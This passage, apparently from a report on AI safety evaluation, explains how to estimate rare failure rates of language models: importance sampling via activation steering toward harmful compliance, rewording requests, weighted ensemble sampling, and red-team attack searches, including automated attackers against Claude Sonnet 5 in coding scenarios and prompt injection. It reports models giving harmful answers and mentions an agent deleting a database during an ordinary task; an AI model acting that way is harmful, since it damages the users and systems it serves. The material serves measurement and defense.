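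The pilot was far too small to answer this question. Detecting a difference of Δ between two indices near zero takes at least 15.7/Δ² scores beyond the threshold for each model. For a difference of 0.10, that is 1,570 scores per model, which would require 31,400 prompts if the threshold marks the worst 5%. A difference of 0.05 would require 125,600 prompts at the same threshold.

None of the six pairs of models met all the conditions, but this is weak evidence that their tails have the same shape. Only one pair had similar enough means and worst-case averages, and the two models' indices differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10. In Zhou's simulations, the procedure detected a true difference of exactly 0.10 only about 46% of the time. The procedure has also never confirmed a difference on real data, so it may be too strict.

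The results give a reason to distrust any forecast that hasn't been checked against larger samples, especially one that relies on ten data points. They don't refute Jones and colleagues, who assumed a shape but did check their forecasts this way.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by sampling from an altered model that fails more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the original model gives an answer x with probability p(x) and the altered one gives it with probability q(x), each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. From k samples, the estimated rate is

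$$\hat{r}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the altered model gives one once in five attempts, and every harmful answer is 2,000 times more likely under the altered model. Then 500 samples from the altered model would include about 100 harmful answers. Each counts as only 1/2,000 to correct for the higher likelihood, so the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who took 500 samples from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

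Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shifted the internal activations of five small open models to make them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Testing a single answer per request can mislead. When Angell and colleagues took only each model's most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. Across 10,000 ordinary samples, Llama answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%.

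A model's failure rate on one request doesn't establish its overall failure rate, because rewording the request can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. To estimate the overall rate, an evaluator therefore also has to sample requests in the proportions in which users will make them.

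Importance sampling can give very inaccurate estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. Suppose half of the original's failures are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 samples. A test of 500 samples will almost certainly miss them, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the test does catch one, that one answer counts as five failures and makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

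The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have. Like any estimate of a rare rate, its result depends on the grader's accuracy. If a grader wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look about 11 times as high.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model rather than an altered one. They periodically shift sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, and report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling.

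### Searching for failures

An evaluator can also search for inputs that make a model fail, by having people or another model try many attacks and improve the promising ones. This can find a dangerous failure that random testing would miss, and the developer can then fix it. But the share of attacks that succeed isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, because the evaluator selected those inputs for being likely to cause failures. A search usually includes no correction for this, whereas in importance sampling, which also favours failures, the evaluator records by how much and corrects for it.

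An attack's success rate depends heavily on the attacker. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning on, against two automated attackers in the same 40 coding scenarios. The older attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts and the stronger one in 19.5%. With extended reasoning off, the older attacker's rate fell to 0.15% and the stronger one's rose to 40.3%, so which setting looked safer depended on the attacker.

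Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures may find some so rare that no user will ever encounter them, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with importance sampling over inputs, which often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures and so estimates their rate as zero.

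Searching for inputs that make models fail is more useful for comparing them when real attackers will search too, as they do with prompt injection. If the same attacker gets the same number of attempts against each model, the success rates show which model better resists that attacker, but not which is less likely to delete a database during an ordinary task.
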